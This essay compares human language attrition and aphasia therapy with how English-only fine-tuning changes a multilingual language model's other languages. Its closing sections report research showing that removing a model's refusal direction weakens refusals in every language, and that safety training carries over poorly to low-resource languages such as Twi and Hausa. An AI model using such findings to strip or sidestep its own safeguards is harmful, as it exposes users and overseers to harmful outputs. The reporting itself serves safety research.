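New learning can also interfere with words that people have known for years. In *New in, old out* (Mickan, Slesareva and colleagues, 2024), Dutch speakers took an English vocabulary test and then learned Spanish words for things they could already name in English. Radboud University reported that the Spanish words made the English ones harder to retrieve. The researchers attributed this mainly to competition and recommended continuing to practise English. This experiment is closer to fine-tuning than the others because people were learning something new, not just using what they already knew.

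### Coming home from abroad

If competition matters this much in the laboratory, it should also help predict who forgets a language in ordinary life. Most earlier studies of language learners found no consistent relationship between how much people used their languages and how much they forgot, but these studies often relied on people's memories of their own habits, sometimes over many years.

In *Individual differences in foreign language attrition*, Mickan, McQueen and colleagues (2023) followed 97 German students through a semester in Spain and their first six months back home, asking them monthly about their language use. The students' scores on a Spanish vocabulary test rose by an average of 17 percentage points while they were abroad. After they returned, scores fell by only 4 points on average, though individual changes ranged from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 12.

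Students who kept using Spanish forgot less of it. But they also had less time for German or English, so this finding alone can't show whether forgetting came from lack of practice or from competition between languages. The researchers therefore also asked the students to list as many words as they could beginning with a given letter, in German and in English. Students whose German improved on this test lost more Spanish, as competition would predict. Those whose English improved lost less Spanish, the opposite of what the laboratory results suggest. Perhaps some students were more active in foreign languages generally. All the students used German more than English, so the study was unlikely to detect harm from heavy use of English.

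People also lose some fluency in their native language while abroad. In the best-known study, Linck, Kroll and Sunderman (2009) compared English speakers who had spent a semester in Spain with others studying Spanish in a classroom. Bailey and colleagues report that the students in Spain produced fewer English words when asked to list members of a category or a similar set, and that their English had recovered six months later. Baus and colleagues (2013) tested German speakers at the beginning and end of a semester in Spain. By the end, they named pictures in German more slowly, at least when the German and Spanish words were not similar.

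Linck and colleagues interpreted their result as inhibition of English, which learners in Spain presumably need to suppress all day. The students' recovery at home fits this interpretation, since they no longer needed to suppress English, but it fits other explanations equally well because they had also gone back to speaking English every day.

The pattern is similar after longer stays abroad. Bailey and colleagues review studies in which people who had lived abroad for years used a narrower range of words when speaking freely or retelling a story in their first language. The missing words were mostly uncommon. Tests of single words did not always detect a problem, so some of the difficulty may lie in putting words together while speaking. People who had more contact with their second language tended to lose more of their first.

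### Is it just lack of practice?

The main rival explanation is disuse. Gollan and colleagues have argued that bilinguals are slower to find words because they divide their speaking time between two languages and so practise each word less. They call this the weaker-links or frequency-lag account. Common words get plenty of practice either way, so the difference should be largest for rare words. This account doesn't require suppression, or any competition between the two words for an object.

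This account explains why people who live abroad lose uncommon words first. Gollan and Acenas (2004) also found that bilinguals have fewer tip-of-the-tongue experiences, in which people know a word but can't quite produce it, for words they can translate. If translations mainly interfered with each other, knowing both should have caused more of these experiences. However, words people know in both languages may also be more familiar in general.

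Disuse can't explain every difficulty in recalling words. Kreiner and Degani (2015) found that bilinguals had more tip-of-the-tongue experiences in their first language after watching a ten-minute video in their second. Ten minutes is far too short for a language to fade from lack of practice. Disuse also can't explain why the Dutch speakers forgot some of their new Spanish words more than others, since all the words had gone unused for the same length of time.

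Bahrick (1984) studied people who had learned Spanish at school. He found that much of the loss came early, while some basic vocabulary survived more than 25 years without use. The amount of Spanish they had used since school did not predict how much they remembered. This is only weak evidence against disuse as a cause of forgetting, because almost all of them had used very little Spanish, so their use hardly varied.

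Many researchers combine the two explanations. In Paradis's activation threshold hypothesis, using a word lowers the activation needed to retrieve it. This threshold rises gradually when the word goes unused, and also rises when the speaker suppresses the word in favour of a competitor. A German student's Spanish could therefore become harder to retrieve for both reasons, and a vocabulary test six months later would not show how much each had contributed.

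The comparison with AI depends heavily on whether disuse or competition causes most human attrition. A stored model's weights don't change when nobody uses them, so its Czech won't fade just because everyone writes to it in English. If human attrition comes mostly from disuse, it resembles fine-tuning only in its outcome. The laboratory studies of competition are a better parallel, but the losses they have produced are small and mostly affect words that people had learned a day or two earlier.

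### Relearning a forgotten language

People who can't recall a foreign word often haven't lost it completely. Hansen and colleagues (2002) and de Bot and colleagues (2004) found that people relearn seemingly forgotten foreign words faster than they learn new ones. Apparent forgetting also depends on the test. Mickan and colleagues note in their 2019 review that recognition tests have sometimes found little or no loss after years without practice, while tests that ask people to produce words have found losses within a year. They conclude that language attrition is mainly a problem of accessing words in memory.

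That evidence comes from languages people learned after their first. Children adopted abroad are a harder test because they can lose their first language so thoroughly that they remember none of it as adults. Pallier and colleagues (2003) studied eight adults who were born in Korea and adopted by French families between the ages of three and eight. These adults were no better than native French speakers at picking out Korean sentences from recordings in several languages. Brain scans did not show a distinctive response to Korean either, so French seemed to have replaced it.

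Bowers, Mattys and Gage (2009) tested relearning instead. Their participants were native English speakers who had been exposed to Hindi or Zulu as children but no longer consciously remembered the language. They practised distinguishing pairs of Hindi or Zulu sounds that English speakers find hard to tell apart. Participants under 40 improved with training, but those over 40 did not, and neither did young people who had never known the languages. The study was very small, so the apparent effect of age could be chance, but the younger participants' progress suggests that some knowledge of the language had survived.

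Pierce and colleagues (2014) found a trace of a lost language without retraining. They scanned the brains of 48 girls aged 9 to 17 while the girls distinguished Chinese tones, the pitch changes that separate one word from another. Some had been born in China, adopted by French-speaking families at an average age of about 13 months, and had not heard Chinese for more than 12 years. Their brains responded like those of girls who spoke both Chinese and French, with activity in a left-side region involved in processing speech sounds. Girls who had only known French used a region on the right instead.

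The tests are a likelier reason for the difference from Pallier's result than how much of the language the children had learned, since the Korean adoptees were older when they left and should have known more. Pallier and colleagues tested whether people recognised Korean without any retraining, while Bowers and colleagues gave people repeated practice and Pierce and colleagues looked at a feature of speech that babies begin to learn in their first year. A failed recognition test is therefore weak evidence that nothing remains. But Bowers's and Pierce's teams found traces of sounds and did not find that participants had kept any words.

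## Do similar languages suffer more, and is a shared mental resource to blame?

Holding back one language might harm others by using up a limited supply of mental control that all of a speaker's languages share. In that case, the speaker should have trouble in every language, not mainly in similar ones, and in other demanding tasks too. If only similar languages suffered, the more likely cause would be overlap between their words or grammar.

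### Switching between close languages and dialects

In Costa and Santesteban's 2004 study, highly proficient bilinguals had equal switch costs in both directions, but they spoke Spanish and Catalan, which are closely related. Costa, Santesteban and Ivanova tested the effect of similarity in 2006. Their first experiment, summarised by Shelly (2007), included speakers of Spanish and Basque, which are unrelated, and their switch costs were also equal. The costs became unequal only when one language was very weak, such as a fourth language or a set of newly taught words. According to *Asymmetric Switch Costs in Numeral Naming and Number Word Reading*, Costa and colleagues kept the idea that languages speakers know well have separate thresholds, but concluded that speakers rely on inhibition when a language is too new to have one.

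So the pattern depended on how well people knew the languages, not on how similar the languages were. But similarity could still affect the size of the slowdown. Switching between Spanish and Catalan could slow people more than switching between Spanish and Basque, even if the slowdown were equal in both directions within each pair.

Dialects are an extreme case of similarity. In *Can monolinguals be like bilinguals?*, Kirk, Kempe and colleagues tested 32 Germans who sometimes used Öcher Platt, the dialect of Aachen, and 32 Scots who knew the dialect of Dundee. Switching between the dialect and the standard language slowed them down equally in both directions. Another 16 English speakers, who learned the Dundee words for the experiment, slowed down more when switching back into standard English than into the dialect. In *Language control in regional dialect speakers* (2021), Kirk, Declerck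 and colleagues found that people from Orkney slowed down more when switching into their dialect, the variety they were stronger in.

Keeping two varieties apart evidently takes some control even when they share most of their vocabulary. These experiments included no distant language pair for comparison, so they can't show whether closeness makes switching harder.

### When a similar word helps

The dialect speakers named things faster when the two varieties had similar words for them, known as cognates. Gullifer, Kroll and Dussias (2013), in *When Language Switching has No Apparent Cost*, found the same advantage when Spanish–English bilinguals read sentences that alternated between the two languages and named a marked word in each. The usual explanation is that a cognate receives activation from both languages. This may also be why the German students in Spain, described earlier, became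 slower only at naming things whose German and Spanish names were not cognates.

Overlap can also lead a speaker into the wrong language. In a study of aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage, a Belgian man recovering from a stroke tried to say in Spanish that a husband falls from a tree. He said "El marido cade del albero", using the Italian words "cade" and "albero" instead of the Spanish "cae" and "árbol".

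### Therapy in one language, effects on another

Therapists often treat a multilingual person with aphasia in only one language, and researchers can then test the others. This is the nearest human equivalent to training a model in one language and testing it in several, although these people have brain damage.

Goral, Norvik and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-language generalization of language treatment in multilingual people with post-stroke aphasia*, pooled 40 studies of 85 people. Therapy clearly improved the treated language and, on average, slightly improved the untreated ones. The benefit depended on how early a person had learned the treated language, but not detectably on how similar the languages were. Two earlier reviews had also found little sign that similarity matters.

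Similarity between particular words or structures may matter more. One of those earlier reviews found that therapy carried over better to cognates than to other words. *Variables and Mechanisms Affecting Response to Language Treatment in Multilingual People* describes the results for cognates as mixed, but suggests that grammar is more likely to carry over when both languages share it. For example, after therapy in English, one man got better at using French prepositions and pronouns, but his native Hebrew improved only on broader measures, such as how well he structured a story.

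The evidence of harm comes from individual patients. Keane and Kiran (2015) treated a man who spoke Amharic, French and English. *Cognitive control in aphasia* (2015), a set of slides on the case, describes damage to his basal ganglia, deep brain structures that help control which language a person uses. After therapy in French, he more often gave French words when asked for English ones, and after therapy in English he did the reverse. Neither course of therapy improved the untreated language. But these errors are failures of language consistency, and don't show that he had lost the right words.

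The Belgian man's case allows a more direct test of closeness. Conner, Goral and colleagues (2018), in *The role of language proficiency and linguistic distance in cross-linguistic treatment effects*, gave him 40 hours of therapy in his native Dutch over five weeks. Before and after, they tested seven of his languages on four speaking tasks, counting how many relevant, intelligible words he produced per minute:

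| Language | Family branch | Ability before the stroke | Tasks improved (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch (treated) | Germanic | High | 3 |
| German | Germanic | High | 2 |
| English | Germanic | High | 2 |
| French | Romance | High | 4 |
| Italian | Romance | High | 3 |
| Norwegian | Germanic | Lower | 1 |
| Spanish | Romance | Lower | 0 |

Among his strong languages, French improved most and German, the closest to Dutch, improved least. Conner and colleagues suggest that German benefited from the therapy but also faced more competition from Dutch. German still improved, so this is a smaller benefit rather than a loss.

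The harm appeared in Spanish, where he mixed in more foreign words after the therapy on two of the four tasks, mostly Italian ones. His Norwegian was even weaker, but he mixed no more foreign words into it than before, and those came from several languages. Conner and colleagues propose that Italian had become more active and was similar enough to Spanish to intrude. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from one man, tested three times in each language before the therapy and three times after. He also answered many of the same questions each time, so practice may explain some of his improvement.

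Another patient got worse more generally in a closely related language. Abutalebi and colleagues reported in 2009 on a Spanish–Italian bilingual whose Italian improved with therapy in Italian, but whose native Spanish declined on parts of a standard aphasia test.

### Does a third language disturb the second more than the first?

Dutch speakers found English words harder to retrieve after learning Spanish ones. This shows that learning a third language can interfere with a second, but not that it leaves the first unaffected.

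*Cross-language interaction during sequential anomia treatment in three languages* (Peñaloza, Marte and colleagues, 2025) describes a woman with severe aphasia who grew up speaking Spanish and learned English and French at 15. She had word-finding therapy in French, then Spanish, then English. During the French therapy, her French improved and her English got worse, but her Spanish showed no comparable loss. French is closer to Spanish than to English in family and grammar, so that similarity doesn't explain why her English got worse.

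Her scores fell on English words whose French translations she had not practised, but stayed about the same on the translations of practised words. Perhaps English became less accessible as a whole, while practising a meaning in French protected the English word for it. Peñaloza and colleagues attribute the interference to damage in her basal ganglia. They also suggest that she may sometimes have deliberately used a word from another language because it was the only one she could find.

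In 2009, Miertsch and colleagues described a patient with nearly the opposite result. Therapy in the patient's third language, French, improved their second, English, but not their native German. The second language improved in this patient and worsened in the other, while the first language didn't change in either. Two patients are too few to establish a rule, and neither case shows what happens when a healthy person learns a third language.

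### Does language control share a limited supply?

Psychologists call a control system domain-general if it handles any demanding task, such as ignoring a distraction or doing mental arithmetic, and language-specific if it handles only language. If bilinguals hold back a language using a limited, domain-general supply of control, doing a second demanding task while speaking should be especially hard in their weaker language.

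Borragan, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Exploring Different Types of Inhibition During Bilingual Language Production*, tested this with 53 native Spanish speakers who were also highly proficient in Basque. They named grids of 24 pictures as fast as they could, in one language or the other. Sometimes they heard their own voice through headphones with a delay of 200 milliseconds, which disrupts speech. Sometimes they also had to replace the names of up to three pictures with numbers, such as saying "one" for every frog. These are the average times per grid with normal and delayed sound:

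| | Normal | Delayed | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21.7 s | 23.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Basque | 22.5 s | 24.5 s | 2.0 s |

Speakers were slower in Basque than in Spanish, and slower with the delay, but the delay slowed them no more in Basque than in Spanish. Replacing three names added about 3.4 seconds in Spanish and 2.6 in Basque, so if anything it slowed speakers less in their weaker language. A statistical comparison favoured the hypothesis that language made no difference to these slowdowns, by about 9 to 1 for the delay and 38 to 1 for the replacements.

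This is good evidence against a single shared resource that was already running short, but Basque may have been slower simply because people had practised it less, in which case the experiment hardly measured suppression of Spanish. Borragan and colleagues also acknowledge that processes that interact can still produce delays that add together. The result may not apply to beginners either. As its title indicates, *Second Language Proficiency Modulates the Dependency of Bilingual Language Control on Domain-General Cognitive Control* links the use of general control to how well people know their second language.

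Paap and colleagues go further and question whether a general ability to inhibit exists. They cite Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer (2018), who gave people 11 tasks that supposedly require inhibition. If these tasks relied on one ability, people who did well on one should have tended to do well on the others, but the researchers found little sign of this. Even scores on two versions of the same task, in which people respond to a central arrow or letter and ignore those beside it, do not correlate. These scores are differences between two response times and can be unreliable, which makes correlations hard to detect. Still, there is little reason to assume that people who are good at ignoring distracting arrows are also good at suppressing a language.

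Paap and colleagues also discuss some of the best evidence for inhibition across languages, which comes from experiments by Neumann and colleagues. People name one word while ignoring another, then decide whether a string of letters in their other language is a real word. They are slower if it translates the word they ignored, but only when the ignored word was in their first language. This fits the idea that stronger words need more suppression. However, if people suppressed each word only as much as necessary, words in both languages should return to their normal level and neither should cause a delay. The inhibition account therefore works only if people suppress first-language words more than necessary. The delay might instead come from memory, because seeing the translation reminds people that they just ignored the word.

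### The bilingual advantage

If speaking two languages exercises a general control system, bilinguals might become better at other tasks that need it. Psychologists have argued about this "bilingual advantage" for years. In 2018, Lehtonen and colleagues pooled 152 studies of adults. They found a very small advantage in inhibition, task switching and working memory, but it disappeared when they corrected for publication bias, the tendency for positive results to be published more often.

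Individual studies still conflict. *Shifting Gear in the Study of the Bilingual Advantage* found that bilinguals slowed down less when they switched between sorting by colour and sorting by shape, but it had only about 30 participants. *Effects of language background on executive function*, which had over 200 participants, found that switching slowed multilingual people by an average of 284 milliseconds and monolinguals by 299, a difference that could easily be chance. Paap and colleagues had also found no bilingual advantage in three switching tasks with more than 200 students.

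Bilinguals could use a general system every day to control their languages and still show no advantage, because everyone else exercises that system too. The comparison group is also a problem, because many "monolinguals" switch between a dialect and a standard language. *Language control in regional dialect speakers* argues that researchers need to check for this. These studies are therefore better evidence against a training effect than against a shared system.

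### What brain scans add

Brain scans can show more directly whether general control areas are active. The multiple-demand network is a set of areas, mainly in the frontal and parietal lobes, that become more active when almost any task gets harder. It lies close to the language network, and the boundaries vary from person to person. Wolna and colleagues therefore located both networks in each of the 41 Polish speakers whose data they analysed. They found the language network by comparing clear speech with distorted speech, and the multiple-demand network by comparing a hard visual memory task with an easy one.

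When people named pictures in Polish after English, their multiple-demand network was more active than when they had used only Polish. Their language network showed no reliable change. The difference between the two networks was not statistically significant (p = 0.058), so we can't be sure that the effect was limited to general control.

The researchers also looked at areas that were active during the Stroop task, in which people name the colour a word is printed in and ignore the word itself. Neither these areas, which help resolve interference, nor areas involved in searching for words were reliably more active after English. Wolna and colleagues suggest that the interference may be between the rules for speaking each language, not between individual words. Alternatively, speaking English may leave people more alert and cautious for a while. In that case they should also be slower at tasks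 that don't involve language, but nobody had tested this directly.

The same participants were also slower and less accurate when naming pictures in English than in Polish. Wolna, Szewczyk and colleagues (2024), in *Domain-general and language-specific contributions to speech production in a second language*, found that speaking English produced more activity in the multiple-demand network than speaking Polish, mainly on the left side. Activity in the language network as a whole was about the same for both languages, although one left frontal area responded more to English. A right frontal area that researchers associate with stopping unwanted responses was no more active in English. Wolna and colleagues concluded that people may not need to inhibit Polish if they can speak English without switching languages.

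These results are compatible with those of Borragan and colleagues, because two tasks can activate the same network without exhausting it. Activity in the multiple-demand network also shows only that a task is difficult, not that the difficulty comes from suppressing a language.

### What "taxes shared resources" can mean

For healthy speakers, "shared mental resource" is a reasonable phrase if it means that using a weaker language, or returning to a stronger one afterwards, takes extra effort and involves brain areas used for general control. Little evidence supports the stronger claim that suppressing one language uses up a resource that the others then lack. The aphasia cases might show what happens when control is scarce. Peñaloza and colleagues' patient scored 13 out of 36 on a nonverbal test on which healthy people averaged about 25. But that test mainly measures visual reasoning, and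 her stroke had also damaged areas that process language, so her case doesn't distinguish the effects of scarce control from those of other damage.

The phrase can also mean that two languages share words, meanings or structures, so changing how easily a speaker can access one language affects the other. This kind of sharing can help, as with cognates, or cause intrusions, as with the Belgian man's Italian. Of these meanings, this one is closest to languages sharing weights in a model.

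## Why does training a model in one language change its others?

A multilingual model uses the same weights for all its languages, so training it in English can also change how it behaves in Czech. The effect depends on which weights change. Some parts of the model function much the same way in every language, while others mostly affect which language it writes in.

### From one language to shared concepts and back

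A language model processes text in a series of layers, each adjusting the numbers it receives from the one before. Many researchers divide these layers into three stages. The early layers turn French or Hindi text into a form that is similar for every language, the middle layers determine the content of the answer, and the last layers turn that content into words of a particular language.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that when its model Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. These features activated the concept of largeness, which the model then turned into a word in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the "opposite" features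 with "synonym" features from an English prompt, the model gave synonyms in French and Chinese too. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. However, Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

Researchers disagree about whether this shared stage is neutral between languages or essentially English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) tested this by training models on different mixtures of languages. Shared features formed even when no language dominated the training text, so a model doesn't need English to connect other languages. In models that learn mostly from English, the shared stage may still be closer to English than to other languages.

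*LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) measured where in a model languages become more alike and where they separate. It gave models the same exam questions in English and five other languages and compared the internal numbers at each layer, on a scale where 1 means two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the middle layers of Qwen-3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, English scored about 0.99 with Spanish and French, 0.95 to 0.97 with Arabic and Japanese, and just under 0.9 with Hindi. The languages separated again near the final layers. They separated much more in BLOOM, an older multilingual model, where the score for English and Arabic fell to 0.36. These scores average over a whole prompt, so they can hide differences between individual words.

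Better evidence for the last stage comes from training it alone. Tamo and colleagues fine-tuned only the last two layers of Qwen and the last layer of BLOOM, which they report as 3 to 5% of the weights. Before this training, when the instructions were in English and the question was in another language, Qwen answered in the question's language only 8% of the time. Afterward it did so more than 99% of the time, and its accuracy rose from 61% to 74%. Training randomly chosen layers instead also got Qwen to use the right language on this test, but its accuracy fell to under 2%.

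Replies in the wrong language can hide most of what a model has learned. *CoCo-CoLa* (Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) fine-tuned four models on quiz questions in English and then tested them in six other languages, accepting correct answers in either English or the language of the question. It left out questions whose answer is the same in both languages. With Italian questions, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 8% to 51%, but the share of its correct answers that were in Italian fell from 51% to 10%. Multiplying these figures shows that correct answers in Italian rose only from about 4% to 5% of all questions, so a test that accepted only Italian would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

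The other models and languages showed the same pattern. After the English training, only 9 to 20% of correct answers were in the language of the question, compared with about half before. This offers a simpler explanation for the Czech case, in which a model trained on English refusals often replied in the wrong language. The quiz training pushed replies into English without teaching the models to refuse or avoid anything, so the Czech result may also have happened because all the examples were in English, rather than because they were refusals.

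### What one training step does

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how badly the model's output fits some set of examples. Let S be the loss for refusing harmful requests in English, and let C be the same model's loss on ordinary Czech text, which the training ignores. Each loss has a gradient, a list with one number per weight showing how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Call these lists g_S and g_C. A training step moves every weight a little way against g_S:

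new weights = old weights − η · g_S

Here η is the size of the step. To estimate what this does to Czech, multiply the change in each weight by how sensitive C is to that weight, and add up the results:

change in C ≈ g_C · (new weights − old weights) = −η · (g_S · g_C)

The expression in the last brackets is a dot product, found by multiplying the first numbers in the two lists together, then the second numbers, and so on, and adding up the results. If it is positive, C falls and the model gets better at Czech, and if it is negative, the model gets worse.

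Here is an illustration with invented numbers, for a model with only three weights. Suppose that g_S = (2, 1, 0) and η = 0.01. The table shows how one step of English refusal training would affect a close language and a distant one, depending on whether their gradients agree with it:

| Other language | Its gradient | Dot product with g_S | Change in its loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close, agrees | (1, 2, 0) | 4 | −0.04 (better) |
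| Close, conflicts | (−1, −2, 0) | −4 | +0.04 (worse) |
| Distant, agrees | (0.5, 0, 2) | 1 | −0.01 (better) |
| Distant, conflicts | (−0.5, 0, 2) | −1 | +0.01 (worse) |

For the top row, the dot product is (2 × 1) + (1 × 2) + (0 × 0) = 4, and −0.01 × 4 = −0.04. The close language depends on the two weights that the English training changes, while the distant one depends mostly on the third, which doesn't change. Overlap makes the effect four times as large in this example, but it doesn't determine whether the effect is good or bad. Two languages can even overlap completely with no net effect. With a gradient of (1, −2, 0), the benefit from the first weight would cancel the harm from the second.

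The four gradients in the table have almost the same length. In a real model, a language with little training text might have a longer one, and English training could then affect that language more than it affects a language closer to English.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses a more detailed version of this equation to study over-refusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests. It tracks only the first piece of text in each reply, because that largely determines whether the model refuses. The first piece may also affect which language the reply is in. If English-only training makes openings such as "I" or "Sorry" more likely after any prompt, the model may start its reply to a Czech prompt in English and continue in English.

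The rule also suggests a way to protect an ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) removes the part of each safety step that lies along the gradients of chosen general abilities, so that the step's dot product with each of those gradients is zero. In the example above, protecting the close language whose gradient conflicts would change the training direction from (2, 1, 0) to (1.2, −0.6, 0). The language would stop getting worse, but the refusal loss would fall by 0.018 per step instead of 0.05. This protects only the abilities the developer thought to include, and only approximately.

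It is approximate because the rule describes one small step, and fine-tuning takes many. There is some reason to extend it further: *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, found that the similarity between two examples' gradients stayed fairly stable throughout training, though it demonstrated this with handwritten digits. A bigger problem arises when a model is already about as good at Czech as it can be. Then g_C is close to zero, and the rule predicts almost no change. But C is at a low point, so moving far enough in almost any direction makes it rise:

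change in C ≈ ½ · h · d²

Here d is the distance the weights have moved and h is how sharply C curves in that direction. A long run of English training could therefore damage the model's Czech even if the two languages did not conflict at the start.

### How far the model drifts

How far training moves a model also matters in practice, but the distance between its old and new weights is a poor measure of this. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a way to predict how much a model forgets. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model on maths, science questions or the use of software tools, then tested it on unrelated tasks. Supervised fine-tuning caused substantial forgetting, while reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own correct answers, caused very little, even when both methods improved the new skill equally.

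The size of the weight changes did not consistently predict the forgetting. The best predictor was how far the model's answers on the new task had drifted from those of the original model. They measured this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over possible answers of p₀ · log( p₀ / p )

Here p₀ and p are an answer's probabilities before and after training, as in the formula for DPO. The divergence is zero if the probabilities haven't changed.

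An experiment on a much smaller network shows why the training method makes a difference. The network learned to classify handwritten digits as odd or even by answering with any digit of the same kind, so "2" and "8" were both correct for a picture of a 4. Reinforcement learning let it keep most of its existing preferences among the correct answers, whereas supervised fine-tuning imposed an arbitrary choice. Forgetting was measured by how well the network still recognised pictures of clothes. Drift accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in this network and 71% in the language models. When the supervised labels were chosen to keep drift as low as possible, supervised fine-tuning caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

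The refusal training in the Czech case used fixed answers rather than ones the model produced as it learned, so one might expect it to make the model drift more than reinforcement learning would. This study didn't test other languages, though. The KL divergence on English prompts is also a single number for the whole model, so it might predict that something will get worse, but not whether that will be Czech, Hindi or arithmetic.

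### Do languages compete for room?

Adding languages to a model of fixed size can make it worse at each of them, a problem known as the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied it as part of a project with 774 training experiments, using models of between 10 million and 8 billion weights. They described the loss in each language with this formula:

loss = L∞ + A · K^φ / N^α + B · K^ψ / D^β

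K is the number of languages, N the number of weights and D the amount of training text in the language concerned. L∞ is the loss that no amount of training could remove, and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimated. φ was 0.11, which means that each extra language uses some of the model's capacity. But ψ was −0.04, so each language also needs slightly less text of its own, because it benefits from training on the others.

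To support four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them, a model would need to be 1.4 times as large and train on 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 32% less text per language. Languages therefore compete for the model's capacity, but only mildly, and larger models reduce this competition.

These results concern models that learn all their languages together. If a batch of English text damages Czech during that training, later Czech text can repair the damage. English-only fine-tuning includes no Czech text to do this, and it adds no new language that would need capacity. Limited capacity is therefore a weak explanation for what happened to Czech, although the joint-training experiments are useful for studying which languages interfere with each other.

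Longpre and colleagues compared models trained on one language with models trained half on that language and half on another. A pair of languages scores zero if the bilingual model needs exactly twice as much text to match the monolingual model in the first language. The score is positive if the second language helps and negative if it interferes. They measured 80 pairs directly and estimated scores for the remaining pairs among 38 languages.

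Training a model in Spanish, Catalan or Portuguese helped it in the other two, and Swedish and Norwegian also helped each other. On average, though, languages interfered with one another, less when they shared a script (−0.23) than when they didn't (−0.39). Belonging to the same language family also reduced interference, but by less than sharing a script. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, while help between unrelated languages, such as Russian and Vietnamese, was often one-sided.

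*Interference Matrix* (2025), a study of 83 languages, also found that interference followed script more closely than language family. It tested encoders, which are models that analyse text but don't write it. Languages with little training text were the most vulnerable. One likely reason script matters so much is that languages with the same alphabet can share pieces of words.

Similarity in grammar also matters. *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models* (2025) found that small bilingual models shared more grammar between Dutch and English than between Greek and English, though Greek's different alphabet may have contributed. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that mechanisms for grammar carried over better between languages with similar structures, and that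 the amount of training text made little difference. The paper proposes testing whether the same pairs of languages influence each other more in bilingual people.

When a model learns several languages together, then, similarity between them mostly helps. That is evidence against a general rule that training harms related languages more. But later training in only one language could still harm related ones, because the overlap that lets Spanish improve Portuguese would also spread harm from one to the other.

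### Switching off one language

A more direct experiment is to disable the parts a model uses for one language and then test it in others. Researchers look for neurons (single units within a layer) that matter mainly for one language and set their output to zero.

Related languages share some of these neurons. In a model for South-East Asian languages, *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) found strong overlap between Indonesian and Malay, and some overlap among Italian, French and Portuguese. Chinese and Japanese, which are unrelated but share many written characters, overlapped too. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found that activating neurons for a Romance or Germanic language consistently improved a model's performance in other languages of the same family.

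*How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) switched off the neurons associated with one language, including those it shared with some others, yet performance in the other languages did not change significantly. The shared neurons were spread fairly evenly over many languages, so no single language lost much.

*CRANE* (2026) chose neurons by how much the model's output depended on them, not just by how active they were. Switching off the neurons chosen for Vietnamese in Llama 2 cut accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%, about the level of guessing on its four-choice questions. Performance in other languages changed less. Switching off neurons chosen by activity alone had small, similar effects in every language, so studies that choose neurons this way may miss damage to related languages because they hardly damage the target language.

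Results also depend on the choice of test. *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025) found that switching off a language's neurons made the model worse at predicting text in that language without a matching fall in its task scores. This suggests that a model can lose fluency in a language without losing what it knows.

Suppressing a language sometimes makes the model answer in another one. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) switched off neurons that move content from the shared stage towards the output language. A Llama 3 model then often produced gibberish, but sometimes gave a sensible answer in another language, such as English. *Language Arithmetics* switched off English and French in a similar model, and the replies moved mainly to Russian, with some in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. This suggests that closeness doesn't decide which language takes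 over, since Italian and Spanish are closer to French than Russian is.

*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (2025) used only English prompts to locate 3,000 neurons for each of several types of fact. Switching off the neurons for one type lowered accuracy on those facts in nearly all of the languages tested, including Chinese and Japanese. Training that suppresses a concept is therefore likely to affect many languages, close or distant, while disabling the neurons for one language mostly affects that language.

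### Is refusal itself shared?

Whether safety training spreads depends on which of these it resembles. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) used DPO with English examples to make several models less toxic. Averaged across 17 languages, the chance that mGPT, a small multilingual model, would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts fell from 46.8% to 3.9%.

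Li and colleagues traced the change to 36 of the model's nearly 200,000 neurons, which promoted toxic words in many languages at once. The training had made these neurons less active in every language, and turning them down by hand also reduced toxicity in all 17 languages. Li and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models trained this way can still produce toxic text but no longer activate the neurons that lead to it. This is fairly close to what psychologists call inhibition.

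The benefit was also uneven, greatest in Romance and Germanic languages and smallest in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech. It tended to be larger in languages where the model's internal representations of sentences were more similar to those of their English translations (a correlation of 0.73). The intended effect of English training was therefore stronger in languages close to English. However, the four languages that benefited least also had the least training text, so it is hard to say whether closeness to English or the amount of text was responsible.

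Models also seem to share refusal across languages, although refusing a request is a different task from avoiding toxic words. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) compared models' internal activity for harmful and harmless requests in 14 languages. The difference between the two, called the refusal direction, was nearly parallel across languages. Removing the English direction weakened refusals in every language, as did removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction. However, the models separated harmful requests from harmless ones most clearly in English, so a model may have the same means of refusing in Thai but fail to recognise when a request is harmful.

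Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, dispute that this sharing is universal. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in models of 7 to 8 billion weights. For each language, they took the average difference between harmful and safe prompts and calculated how much of the English refusal direction it contained. The share was under 10% in nearly every case, and sometimes negative. The exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at about 27%, but the share for Swahili was negative in two other models. Rewording the prompts to suit local culture made little difference to the overall result.

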